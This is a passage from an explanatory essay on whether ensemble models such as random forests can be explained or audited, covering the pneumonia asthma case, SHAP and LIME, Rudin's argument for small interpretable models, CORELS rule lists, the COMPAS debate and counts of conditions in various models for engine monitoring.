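| LogitBoost, another ensemble method | 0.849 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

The curves showed the asthma pattern again, and two that the original project had not noticed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana adds that the old neural network had probably learned such patterns too, but the team missed them because the rule program did not happen to produce rules about them.

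One reply is that the model was accurate but unsuited to its planned use. An insurer estimating how many patients will die under normal care should expect fewer deaths among those with asthma. Caruana (2022) accepts this point in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, saying that the original model is good for an insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

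The data may also be to blame. If the records had described each patient's treatment in detail, even a simple model could have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. On this view, the remedy is to match the data to the decision and then test the model in a trial, whether or not anyone can read it. But people can't correct a mismatch until they notice it, and in this project they noticed it by reading a rule. A trial in which the model decided who went home could have exposed the error only by putting asthma patients at risk. A safer test would be to run the model alongside the doctors without acting on its predictions, and to review the cases where the two disagree.

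The case is a good argument for reading a model before using it, but it does not show that hospitals must give up accuracy to do so. In the 2015 comparison, the readable model was slightly more accurate than the forest. But it had 56 curves and maps to read, about twice the 20 or 30 indicators that Rabenoro and colleagues thought an operator could handle.

The amount of human control also matters. Blackman, who reviewed the published arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against opaque medical systems that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. By the same distinction, the case against autonomous systems does not apply to engine monitoring as long as an operator makes the final decision, though the operator still needs something to base that decision on.

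### Explaining the forest as a whole

Breiman's own method for examining a forest is permutation importance. For each tree, the algorithm takes the training cases that the tree did not see, shuffles one input's values among them and runs them through the tree again. Shuffling breaks the link between that input and the class but leaves everything else the same. If the forest's error rises from 8 to 12 percent, the input's importance is a 50 percent increase in error.

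On the hepatitis data, two of the 19 inputs stood out. A forest that used either one alone had an error of 14.3 percent, close to the full forest's 12.3 percent. Using both didn't reduce the error further, because they carried almost the same information. Logistic regression had given neither of them much weight.

Redundancy can also make this measure misleading. In the engine study, 13 of the 23 selected indicators behaved almost identically. If a forest uses all 13 and the algorithm shuffles one, the other 12 still carry the information and the error hardly changes. Each of the 13 can then score low, so an engineer who deleted every low-scoring indicator might remove the whole group, without which the forest could not recognise a jump.

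When engineers at Snecma proposed random forests for engine monitoring in 2010, they used permutation importance. One of them later co-wrote the papers that ruled out forests for operators. The 2010 group already recognized that experts would no longer be able to follow how a forest gets from the measurements to a diagnosis, but they kept the forest and built tools to go with it.

The engineers' first forest predicted how a healthy engine should behave during start-up, given conditions such as the oil temperature. Software could then subtract the prediction from the measurement, so that a cold start would not look like a fault. They trained the forest on 200 of the 305 test-bench starts for which they had data. The importance scores let an expert check that the forest relied on inputs that made physical sense. To decide which scores were too low to matter, the engineers added inputs made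 of random numbers and discarded every real input that ranked below the best random one.

They also built a display that shows the forest's output as a coloured map. The expert chooses two inputs for the map and fixes all the others, then can move a slider for a third input, such as fuel flow, to see how the map changes. A second forest estimated how reliable each prediction was, and in the start-up example its estimates had a correlation of −0.82 with the size of the actual errors. These estimates would be useful to an operator even without an explanation, because they show when to be more sceptical of a prediction.

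The evidence on diagnosis was thin. The engineers simulated 60 cases, ten of a healthy engine and ten of a fault in each of five parts, then trained a forest on 42 and tested it on the other 18. It classified all 18 correctly, and the inputs with the highest importance were ones experts already watch, such as fuel flow and core speed. But a perfect result on 18 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to 15 percent, and the forest's out-of-bag score was only 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The engineers described these as easy cases. They did not report any expert using the tools to find a mistake.

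The display would also be of little help with Snecma's later data, which has 810 binary indicators. These form 327,645 pairs, and the map for each pair would have only four squares, one for each combination of values. Each map would hold for only one setting of the other 808 indicators.

Bastani and colleagues tried a different approach and did find a mistake. Their random forest used 382 inputs from medical records to predict whether a patient would be diagnosed with diabetes. It had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.70 to 0.80 for three simpler kinds of model. The test set had only about 170 patients and 20 diagnoses, so the size of this advantage is uncertain.

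To summarise the forest, they generated artificial patients that resembled the real ones, recorded the forest's prediction for each, and trained a single small tree to imitate those predictions. Because the forest can label as many artificial patients as needed, the tree does not run out of data as it grows. The tree reproduced the forest's predictions with an AUC of 0.94.

Three physicians studied the small tree and noticed that, among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, an additional diagnosis such as abdominal pain or a fungal nail infection moved the prediction from high risk to low. They suggested that patients with more diagnoses see their doctors more often and so receive more help to prevent diabetes. Data on 9,370 patients from other providers supported this. In the same age and cholesterol group, patients with no visits in the past year had a higher rate of diabetes than those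 with one. A health service that used the forest to choose whom to help might have stopped helping patients whose risk was low because they were already getting help.

This is the asthma problem again, and an after-the-fact explanation exposed it in an ensemble. Importance scores would not have exposed it, because none of the inputs in that part of the tree was among the forest's 40 most important. Abdominal pain also correlated slightly positively with diabetes among all patients but negatively in this group. The result comes from three physicians and one dataset, so it shows that the approach can work but not how often. A small tree can imitate the forest well on average and still omit a pattern that affects few patients. Experts' approval of the tree therefore does not rule out such a pattern in the forest, though Bastani and colleagues suggest that approval makes serious bias unlikely.

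### Explaining a single decision

An operator with an alarm on one engine needs to know which inputs caused it. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs, using a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

Suppose a model estimates an 80 percent probability of a fault in an engine with two findings, a jump in exhaust temperature and erratic vibration. The estimate would be 10 percent with neither finding, 30 percent with only the temperature jump and 20 percent with only the erratic vibration. Together the findings add 70 points, but the credit for each depends on which one the calculation adds first. A finding's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders.

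| Order | Credit for temperature | Credit for vibration |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature first | 30 − 10 = 20 points | 80 − 30 = 50 points |
| Vibration first | 80 − 20 = 60 points | 20 − 10 = 10 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | 40 points | 30 points |

The two values add up to exactly 70 points. With more inputs, the number of orders grows so quickly that software has to use shortcuts, but the principle is the same.

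LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, instead fits a simple model around one case. The software creates many altered versions of the engine's data, records the ensemble's output for each, and gives more weight to versions closer to the original. It then fits the simple model, a weighted sum of the inputs, to these outputs. A large coefficient means changing that input tends to change the ensemble's output for engines similar to this one.

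Both methods give the operator a short list of findings with a number for each. The list resembles the list of evidence from a naive Bayes classifier, but it supports fewer conclusions. Two models can use the same two findings differently. One raises an alarm only if both are positive, as the toy forest does when core speed and oil pressure are normal. The other raises an alarm if either is positive.

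| Temperature jump | Erratic vibration | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |

For an engine with both findings, the Shapley value of each is 0.5 under both models. The first model gives all the credit to whichever finding is added second, and the second model gives it to whichever is added first. If the operator discovers that a loose sensor caused the vibration reading, the first model would withdraw the alarm and the second would not. The Shapley values are correct in both cases, but the operator cannot tell from them whether the alarm would be withdrawn.

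Whether LIME distinguishes these two models depends on its settings. If each changed finding halves an altered engine's weight, both findings get a coefficient of 0.67 under the first model and 0.33 under the second. If all four combinations of findings have equal weight, both coefficients are 0.5 under both models.

Shapley values also depend on which group of engines is chosen for comparison. The example above used an engine with neither finding. Suppose instead that the software compares the engine with a fleet in which half of the engines have a temperature jump and a tenth have erratic vibration, independently of each other. Under the first model, the credit for the temperature jump then falls from 0.5 to 0.275 and the credit for the vibration rises to 0.675, even though the engine and the model haven't changed.

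Selbæk and Hammer (2026) point out in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* that different explanation methods routinely disagree about which inputs drive a prediction. The methods measure different things, so disagreement does not mean that one of them is wrong. But an operator who sees only one list of inputs cannot tell how much of it comes from the method's settings.

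Redundant inputs are also a problem for explanation methods that change some inputs and leave others alone. If the software switches off a loose version of an F-test while a stricter version stays positive, it creates an engine that cannot exist. The forest's output for that engine still goes into the explanation, although no training case was like it. A dishonest supplier could exploit this by building a model that detects impossible engines and applies a harmless rule to them, but treats real engines differently. The explanation would then largely describe the harmless rule.

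### How much of the model an explanation contains

Selbæk and Hammer wanted to measure how much an explanation conveys about a model. An explanation that describes how a model uses its inputs should let someone rebuild the model's predictions. For SHAP, they plotted each input's credit against the input's value over many cases and averaged the points into a curve. To predict a new case, they read one number off each curve and added the numbers up. They did the same for LIME.

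They also tested partial dependence. Its curve for age, for example, shows the average prediction if every patient in the data were 40, then if every patient were 41, and so on. They added up the curves and fitted only a constant, so that a clever fitting method could not make up for a poor explanation.

They ran this test on 13 real datasets, with four kinds of black box, including random forests. They scored the rebuilt predictions by R² and, for datasets with two classes only, by AUC. R² is the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the rebuilt predictions reproduce, so a perfect copy scores 1. AUC measures how well the rebuilt predictions predict the true outcome.

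| Predictor | R² with the black box | AUC for the true outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Black box (average of four kinds) | – | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted directly to the data | – | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.798 | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.890 |
| Linear model fitted directly to the data | – | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.540 | 0.845 |

The explanations contain real information. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each curve, R² fell below zero for every method, which is worse than always predicting the average. LIME scored low partly because its coefficients tend to be too small. When they rescaled the curves to fit the black box, LIME's R² rose to 0.762.

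Selbæk and Hammer think their results tend to count against computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's view that high-stakes decisions call for models people can read from the start. The black box was more accurate than the additive model, and its SHAP curves conveyed nearly as much about the outcome. A user could therefore keep the accuracy and lose little of the insight. They add that their test does not settle the debate because it does not cover, for example, whether people can audit or contest a decision.

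The same numbers also support choosing the additive model. Users would give up 0.017 of AUC but see everything the model does. Neither an additive model nor curves that the user adds up can represent an effect that depends on a combination of inputs. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap between the black box and the explanations to these combinations. So the black box's advantage over the additive model comes largely from patterns that the explanations leave out. The explanations are likely to be least informative when the two models disagree about a case, which is when the choice between them matters.

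The averages also hide some bad failures. Selbæk and Hammer left out one dataset because, for one kind of black box, the predictions from partial dependence were so poor that they dominated every average. During development they also found that the standard LIME software stores two copies of its coefficients with opposite signs, and that reading the obvious copy reverses every explanation. They caught this because they were testing the explanations, but an operator would have seen a plausible list of findings with the wrong signs.

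Common quality scores for explanations would not always catch such problems either. Selbæk and Hammer damaged explanations on purpose and checked whether six scores rated the originals higher. Three of the scores, including their own, did so more than 95 percent of the time. A fourth, infidelity, rated the original above a version with shuffled curves in only 35 percent of cases. The last two give higher marks to explanations that concentrate on few inputs, and they usually rated the damaged version higher, so a list of inputs that is short and easy to read does not necessarily describe the model.

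These results do not apply directly to Snecma's forest, whose inputs are all binary. Selbæk and Hammer excluded datasets with more than 60 percent binary inputs, because a curve with only two points cannot show the differences between methods.

### What an operator can check

With either a SHAP list or a naive Bayes classifier, an operator can compare the main findings with the measurements. If the top item is a jump in exhaust temperature and the graph shows no jump, the operator has good reason to doubt the alarm. This may be the most useful check for many alarms, and it works as well with the forest as with the simpler model.

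The difference appears when a finding turns out to be false. In the earlier naive Bayes example, nearly all the evidence for a jump over a drift came from the last indicator. An operator who distrusts that indicator can leave it out and see the odds fall from 3:1 to about even. This answer is exact because the model calculates the odds directly from the listed evidence. Subtracting a Shapley value from the forest's output does not guarantee an exact answer, as the two alarm models showed.

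An operator with access to the forest's software can change the indicator and run the forest again, which gives an exact answer for that engine. This tests a specific doubt better than the explanation does. It becomes laborious when a faulty sensor affects dozens of overlapping indicators, because the operator has to change all of them consistently. The result also doesn't carry over to other engines.

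Someone who reviews the whole model before it enters service faces a similar limit. SHAP values for a few thousand pneumonia patients would probably have shown asthma lowering the neural network's predicted risk, and a doctor could have objected. But even if the explanations show nothing suspicious, there may still be a fault in a combination of inputs that the summary averages away, as happened with the effect of abdominal pain in the diabetes forest. A reviewer who reads every curve and map of the additive model has seen every pattern it contains. The reviewer can also correct a bad curve by redrawing it, while correcting a forest means changing the data or the inputs and retraining it.

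Access to a model is useful only if someone studies it. The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s could read and edit their logistic regression, and they corrected its weight for asthma. The model presumably had a weight for chest pain too, but they did not notice the problem with chest pain until they saw the additive model's curves two decades later.

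## The case that a small model can be as accurate

Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that a model must be less accurate to be interpretable. The claim is mainly about structured data, that is, tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as a person's age or number of past arrests. Rudin writes that when such data is well prepared, random forests and neural networks often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules.

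Part of the evidence comes from Rudin's own work on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City. The records were messy and included repair tickets and accounts of cables from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent. The power company's engineers could read the simple models, and their comments exposed mistakes in the data and in the team's assumptions. Correcting these mistakes improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

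Breiman measured large gaps in accuracy between random forests and single trees. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) accepts that Breiman saw a trade-off but attributes it to the simple models he used, which were linear models and trees from CART, an algorithm published in 1984. A linear model, for example, has to change the predicted risk of reoffending by the same amount for every year of age, but the actual risk falls with age and then levels off.

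CART picks the best split at each step and never reconsiders it, so a good small tree may exist even when CART doesn't find one. Suppose a fault is present only when exactly one of two indicators is positive. If all four combinations are equally common, neither indicator helps predict the fault by itself, and CART may start with some weakly related input instead. A tree that checks one indicator and then the other would make no errors.

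Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, had told Breiman much the same in 2001. All of Hoadley's models with 27 to 36 inputs did equally well on test data, and a readable scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman called this an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm for noisy data and has worked with several colleagues on a theory to explain why.

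### Many models that are almost equally good

The theory starts from an observation of Breiman's, that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters describe the same crimes in different ways. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all models in a class F whose error on the training data is within a margin θ of the best:

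R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

L(f) is the training error or another measure of loss, and f* is the model in F with the lowest loss. If the best tree is wrong on 10 percent of cases and θ is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every tree that is wrong on 11 percent or less. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in F that belong to the set.

Accuracy and interpretability conflict only when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one (*Disciplining Deliberation*, 2024). Rudin argues that noisy outcomes make this set large, and that a large set probably contains a simple model.

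Noise in the outcomes narrows the gap in accuracy between models. Suppose one model is wrong on 5 percent of cases and another on 15 percent. If chance then reverses the outcome in 20 percent of all cases, the first model is wrong on 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 23 percent, and the second on 29 percent, so the gap shrinks from ten points to six. If chance reverses 40 percent of outcomes, the error rates are 41 and 43 percent, and both models fall within a margin of two points.

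If the noise comes from randomness in the outcomes themselves, the two models are almost equally useful. But if clerks recorded 40 percent of the outcomes wrongly, the models only appear equally useful, and the second still makes three times as many real errors as the first. Engine makers rely on experts to label cases by hand, so they would need to know which kind of noise they have before concluding that a small model is as good.

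The next step is to show that a large set of good models is likely to include a simple one. If 1 percent of all models are good, a random sample of 459 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one good model. Semenova, Rudin and Parr prove a theorem with similar reasoning, but simple models are not a random sample of complex ones, and they call the example artificial.

Semenova and colleagues' more realistic theorem makes two assumptions. For every good complex model, some simple model must give nearly the same outputs, and a small change in outputs must cause only a small change in loss. A large Rashomon set then contains many simple models. But the existence of even one accurate simple model follows mainly from the first assumption. If a simple model is within a distance δ of the best complex one, and the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance, the simple model's loss is at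 most Kδ higher, however many other good models there are. The dispute is about whether a short list of rules can come that close to a random forest. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to check on real data.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds an account of how noise leads an analyst to simpler models. Some steps in that account are better supported than others.

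| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Random errors in the labels make a model's loss vary more from case to case | Theorems for several kinds of noise |
| More variation widens the gap between training and test error | A theorem about an upper limit on the gap, and experiments on four datasets |
| The analyst notices the gap and switches to simpler models | Experiments on the same datasets, in which cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out cases) favoured shallower trees as noise increased |
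| Among simpler models, a larger share is close to the best of their class | A theorem for trees with binary inputs, and calculations on 19 datasets |
| Some of these good models are simpler still | The 2019 theorems, with their assumptions |

The theorem for trees requires that every leaf of every good tree classify clearly more cases correctly than incorrectly, and that the data include enough useless inputs that a tree built only from them would be poor. Semenova and colleagues consider both conditions typical in practice.

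They also tested the link between noise and the number of good models directly. They reversed up to 25 percent of the labels in 12 datasets and counted every good tree up to four levels deep. On average, the number of good trees rose with the noise, but they concede that this link rests mostly on experiments. The theory gives a reason to look for a small model but doesn't guarantee that one exists. An easy first check is to run several standard algorithms, because similar scores suggest a large Rashomon set.

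### How to search for a small model

Unlike CART, newer programs compare whole models. Rudin gives the quantity that they minimise:

(number of training errors / n) + λ × size

Here n is the number of training cases, and size is the number of rules in a list or leaves in a tree. The penalty λ is how much accuracy the analyst would give up to remove one rule or leaf. With λ = 0.01, a list of three rules with a 34 percent error rate scores 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. A list of ten rules with a 32 percent error rate scores 0.32 + 0.10 = 0.42, so the program chooses the shorter list.

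There are too many possible lists to try them all. CORELS, a program that Rudin helped to develop, rules out most of them without building them. Rules apply in order, so later rules cannot undo the errors of earlier ones. If the first two rules already misclassify 36 percent of all cases, every list that begins with them scores at least 0.36 + 0.02 = 0.38. Once the program has found a list that scores 0.37, it can discard every list that begins with those two rules. When no candidates remain, it has proved that the best list it found has the lowest possible score for the given data and λ.

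On records of defendants from Broward County, Florida, CORELS took less than a minute to find this list, which predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years:

| Order | Condition | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aged 18 to 20 and male | Arrest |
| 2 | Aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences | Arrest |
| 3 | More than three prior offences | Arrest |
| 4 | Anyone else | No arrest |

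To use it, a person reads down the list and stops at the first condition that applies. A man of 30 with two prior offences meets none of the first three conditions, so the prediction is no arrest.

Anyone reading the list can also see that it predicts arrest for a woman of 21 with three prior offences but not for a woman of 20 with the same record, although younger people generally reoffend more. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) give the list with slightly narrower age bands in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. They do not recommend using it, and their point is that anyone can see what it does and criticise it.

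Programs that build sparse decision trees, which have few leaves, use the same kind of objective. According to Rudin, they now find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. Another program lists every tree in the Rashomon set, so that an expert can choose the one that makes the most sense. Rudin sees the instability of single trees, which people usually consider a flaw, as a sign that there are many good trees to choose from.

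A scoring system adds up whole-number points, as many medical checklists do. The program RiskSLIM sets the points, from −10 to 10 for each input, and penalizes every input a model uses. One of its models uses five items, each worth 1 or −1 points, to estimate the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. A 22-year-old with no prior arrests gets one point for age, which means an estimated risk of 50 percent. A 45-year-old with no prior arrests scores −1, which means an estimated risk of 11.9 percent.

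### Two inputs against COMPAS

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that courts across the United States use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published COMPAS scores for defendants in Broward County, along with records of their later arrests, which let outsiders test the program.

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared COMPAS with untrained people and with a simple formula. They showed each of 400 people recruited online 50 short descriptions of real defendants and asked who would reoffend within two years. According to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, the participants were right 62 percent of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 65 percent of the time. A linear model with two inputs, age and number of prior convictions, was nearly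 as accurate as COMPAS "with its 137 features". Rudin reports that the rule list above, which uses age, prior offences and sex, also had rates of both kinds of error similar to those of COMPAS on the Broward data.

The company that owns COMPAS, equivant, rejected the figure of 137 inputs. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, it said that the risk score uses six inputs and that most of the 137 items assess what help a defendant needs. It also suspected that Dressel and Farid had tested their formula on the same data they fitted it to, which would exaggerate its accuracy. A model with two inputs is less prone to this kind of overfitting than almost any other.

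The program's published documentation explains much of the disagreement about inputs. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, quote its formula for the risk of violent crime, which adds up five weighted terms. Two are the defendant's current age and age at first arrest. The other three are subscales, each of which summarises several answers from the questionnaire:

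| Subscale in the violence score | Questionnaire items |
|---|---|
| History of violence | 9 |
| History of noncompliance | 5 |
| Work and education | 12 |

The formula therefore has five inputs if each subscale counts as one, which is close to equivant's six. It has 28 if each questionnaire item and the two ages are counted separately. In their 2020 reply to the company, Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score depends on at most 26 of the 137 variables. The formula still has more inputs than a two-input model, but far fewer than the headline figure of 137.

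If clerks enter 1 percent of answers wrongly, about 23 percent of defendants will have at least one wrong answer among 26 questionnaire items, compared with 2 percent if there are only two inputs. Rudin makes this argument with more than 130 factors, but a typing error in an answer that the score does not use cannot change the score.

Dressel and Farid's comparison is limited evidence about random forests because COMPAS is not an ensemble. Experts designed it, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if the company published it. The result suggests that a long questionnaire added little accuracy beyond age and criminal record. Rudin and colleagues extend the point to ensembles by citing other studies in which the most powerful machine learning methods predicted recidivism no better than very simple rules.

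The data have problems too. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found an important mistake in the files ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years. The mistake affects every model tested on those files, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the finding that the models are close. *It's COMPASlicated*, by Bao, Zhou and colleagues, warns against using such data as a routine benchmark without regard to how criminal justice works, including the difference between an arrest and a crime.

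All of these predictions are also wrong about a third of the time. They may be equally accurate because reoffending is largely a matter of chance, or because the records lack the facts that would predict it. In the second case, better records could give a complex model an advantage.

### Where a small model must lose

Rudin does not extend the argument to every kind of data. Rudin accepts that the Rashomon effect may be weaker for tasks such as recognizing a chair in a photograph, where the answer is fixed, than for predicting whether someone will be arrested, which depends on events nobody can know in advance. Rudin also accepts that very complex neural networks dominate work on images and language. For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a picture with typical examples, such as the head of a particular bird. People can see how such a network reaches its answer, although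 it is not a small model.

The engine simulations of Rabenoro and colleagues contain little noise, so they are more like classifying a photograph than predicting an arrest. Their forest classified 93.5 percent of the signals in set A correctly, so at most about 6.5 percent of the outcomes were unpredictable from the indicators. Less noise makes differences between models easier to see, and the forest beat naive Bayes by over four points. But naive Bayes double-counts overlapping evidence, which makes it the kind of weak competitor Rudin complains about. An optimised tree or rule list might have come closer to the forest. Real engine data may also be noisier, as the forest's 76.6 percent accuracy on the group's hardest simulation suggests.

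Theory also sets limits on what a small model can do. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat interpretability as a restriction that allows the algorithm to choose only from an approved subset of models. They split a model's error on new cases into two parts:

error = lowest error possible in the class + extra error from learning with limited data

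The first part can never fall when an analyst removes models from the class, because the best one may be among those removed. The second part often does fall, because an algorithm with fewer options is less likely to fit noise. With invented numbers, the restriction can help or hurt depending on the amount of data:

| Training cases | All models | Small models only |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% + 6% = 11% | 8% + 1% = 9% |
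| 100,000 | 5% + 0.2% = 5.2% | 8% + 0.1% = 8.1% |

With enough data, the second part almost disappears. If the best small model is worse than the best model overall, restricting the choice to small models then has to reduce accuracy.

Restricting the choice to small models tends to sacrifice more accuracy when the data have little noise. The extra error from limited data normally shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so 100 times as many cases reduce it to a tenth. When the full class of models contains a nearly perfect one, that error can instead shrink to a hundredth. The small model's main advantage, that it has less of this error, then disappears with fewer cases.

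As an extreme example with no noise, suppose a case is positive whenever an odd number of its ten binary inputs are 1, and all combinations of inputs are equally common. A tree that can check only nine inputs per case will be wrong half the time, because the unchecked input determines whether the total is odd or even. A tree that makes no errors needs 1,024 leaves. A person could apply the same rule by counting, so the loss of accuracy comes from requiring a small tree, not from requiring a readable model.

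Even when an accurate small model exists, finding it may take too long. For example, an alarm might follow a rule of the form "(A and B) or (C and D) or (E and F)", with three groups of conditions joined by "or". Dziugaite and colleagues cite a proof that no fast algorithm can always learn such a rule in that form, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. A fast algorithm can learn an equivalent but longer rule, which joins many clauses like "A or C or E" with "and", but it has to check every possible clause of three conditions or their opposites. With 810 indicators, there are 1,620³ such clauses, or about 4.3 billion, and the resulting rule may be far too long to read.

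Rudin agrees that these searches are hard in the worst case, but replies that real problems are often easier, as the Broward search showed. She adds that in high-stakes work, extra computing and analysts' time cost less than a flawed model. This reply is weaker for engine monitoring, because the 810 indicators allow far more possible conditions than the few facts about each person used in the Broward rules. Rudin claims only that RiskSLIM can handle a moderate number of inputs within minutes. An engineer could select indicators first, but might then discard one that the best small model would use.

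Some evidence also suggests that the accuracy gap is modest in practice. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks in which random forests outperformed the main readable model by less than five percentage points on average. Rudin suspects that many published gaps are inflated because researchers tune their own method carefully and its competitors badly, though people who develop small models have the same incentive to favor their own.

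Because theory can't show in advance whether a given problem has a good small model, Rudin proposes rules about who must look for one. The stricter rule would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. Under the milder rule, the maker of an engine-monitoring system would have to publish the accuracy of a carefully optimised tree or rule list next to the forest's 93.5 percent, and airlines could then judge whether the difference was worth having.

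## What makes an ensemble hard to audit: its inputs or its structure

Rabenoro and colleagues ruled out the random forest for operators because it has too many inputs, and nobody can read 810 values for every diagnosis. Rudin's rule lists and small trees suggest a different problem, that people cannot follow how a forest combines its inputs. An engine maker needs to know which problem it faces, because growing the forest on 20 selected indicators would solve the first but perhaps not the second.

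### How much reading a cut in inputs saves

Suppose a forest has 100 trees and each one branches fully to six levels. Each tree then has 64 leaves, each reached through six conditions, for a total of 384. An auditor would read 38,400 conditions to review the whole model and 600 to review one decision, because a case follows one path of six conditions in each tree.

Cutting the indicators from 810 to 20 changes neither figure, because each of the six conditions on a path can still use a different indicator. An operator would have to compare at most 20 findings with the measurements, but would still have to trace 600 conditions to see how they produced the result.

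Reducing the number of inputs shortens the trees only if the cut is drastic. With three yes-or-no indicators, a tree has at most eight leaves and 24 conditions. A forest of 100 such trees could still contain 2,400 conditions, although a reviewer could see everything the forest does in a table of eight rows, one for each combination of indicators.

Continuous inputs lack even that limit, because a tree can split on a patient's age at 40 and again at 55. Krishnamoorthy trained a forest on three inputs from 306 breast cancer patients, and it had a load of 6,718 conditions. A forest trained on 30 inputs from another breast cancer dataset had a load of 5,101. The software chose between 50 and 100 trees and between four and eight levels for each dataset, so these settings may explain part of the difference.

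Every forest in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) had 100 trees, which allows a cleaner comparison. Among the forests whose trees had five levels, one with 4 inputs had 2,772 nodes (conditions and leaves together) and one with 60 inputs had 2,614.

### Six kinds of model on twelve datasets

The type of model might determine the load if the number of inputs does not. Krishnamoorthy compared six types on twelve datasets, ten of which have fewer than 500 cases. The six include the random forest and two boosted ensembles, XGBoost and LightGBM, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. Another is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model of curves and maps like the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia.

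RuleFit grows an ensemble of trees and turns paths through them into rules. A regression then gives each rule a weight, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. The prediction is the sum of the weights of the rules that apply. The last model, the residual pattern tree ensemble (RPTE), was proposed by Krishnamoorthy. It has at most ten small trees, and no input may appear in more than one of them.

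| Model | Mean AUC | Conditions in the whole model, mean | Conditions in the whole model, median | Conditions for one decision, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.837 | 8,759 | 4,844 | 342 |
| XGBoost | 0.838 | 1,773 | 1,034 | 279 |
| LightGBM | 0.836 | 3,244 | 1,245 | 318 |
| EBM | 0.853 | 13,597 | 514 | 29 |
| RuleFit | 0.831 | 78 | 68 | 78 |
| RPTE | 0.830 | 72 | 37 | 30 |

RuleFit and RPTE used about a hundredth as many conditions as the random forest, and their mean AUC was less than 0.01 lower. One dataset of 88 surgical patients makes this gap look smaller than it is. Every method ranked those patients worse than random guessing would, and the forest did worst, with an AUC of 0.333. Without that dataset, mean AUC rises to 0.883 for the forest and 0.867 for both RuleFit and RPTE.

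The EBM had the highest mean AUC, and researchers usually call it interpretable, but its mean load was higher than the forest's. Nearly all of that comes from one dataset, 11,500 brain recordings with 178 inputs, in which the models had to detect epileptic seizures.

| Model | AUC on the seizure data | Conditions in the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.991 | 145,155 |
| Random forest | 0.993 | 51,150 |
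| LightGBM | 0.996 | 18,080 |
| XGBoost | 0.995 | 9,608 |
| RPTE | 0.990 | 442 |
| RuleFit | 0.987 | 152 |

An EBM's curve has many small steps, each of which counts as a condition. On the seizure data, there are about 815 conditions per input. The EBM is therefore the only model here whose length depends heavily on the number of inputs. It was shorter than the forest on ten of the twelve datasets.

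RuleFit needed only 152 conditions for the same 178 inputs. The breast cancer forest with three inputs was 44 times as long.

### What the count leaves out

The number of conditions is a crude measure of the work of reviewing a model. It exaggerates that work for an EBM, at least when the curves are smooth, because a doctor who looks at the curve for age sees one line that rises or falls and does not read 815 steps one after another.

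It also ignores the work of combining the conditions. The toy forest of three trees had a load of 15. A single tree can match the forest's output on all sixteen combinations of the four indicators. It checks oil pressure (D), then exhaust temperature (A), then vibration (C), then core speed (B), and stops as soon as the answer is certain. Its load is almost the same, at 14, but a reviewer can read the rule directly off the tree. With the forest, the reviewer has to work out which combinations of votes make a majority.

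Some conditions are hard to understand even on their own. RPTE can combine two inputs by arithmetic before it grows a tree. One of its rules for heart patients tests whether resting blood pressure, multiplied by a code for the result of a heart scan, is greater than 290. That counts as one condition, but a cardiologist would struggle to say what it means.

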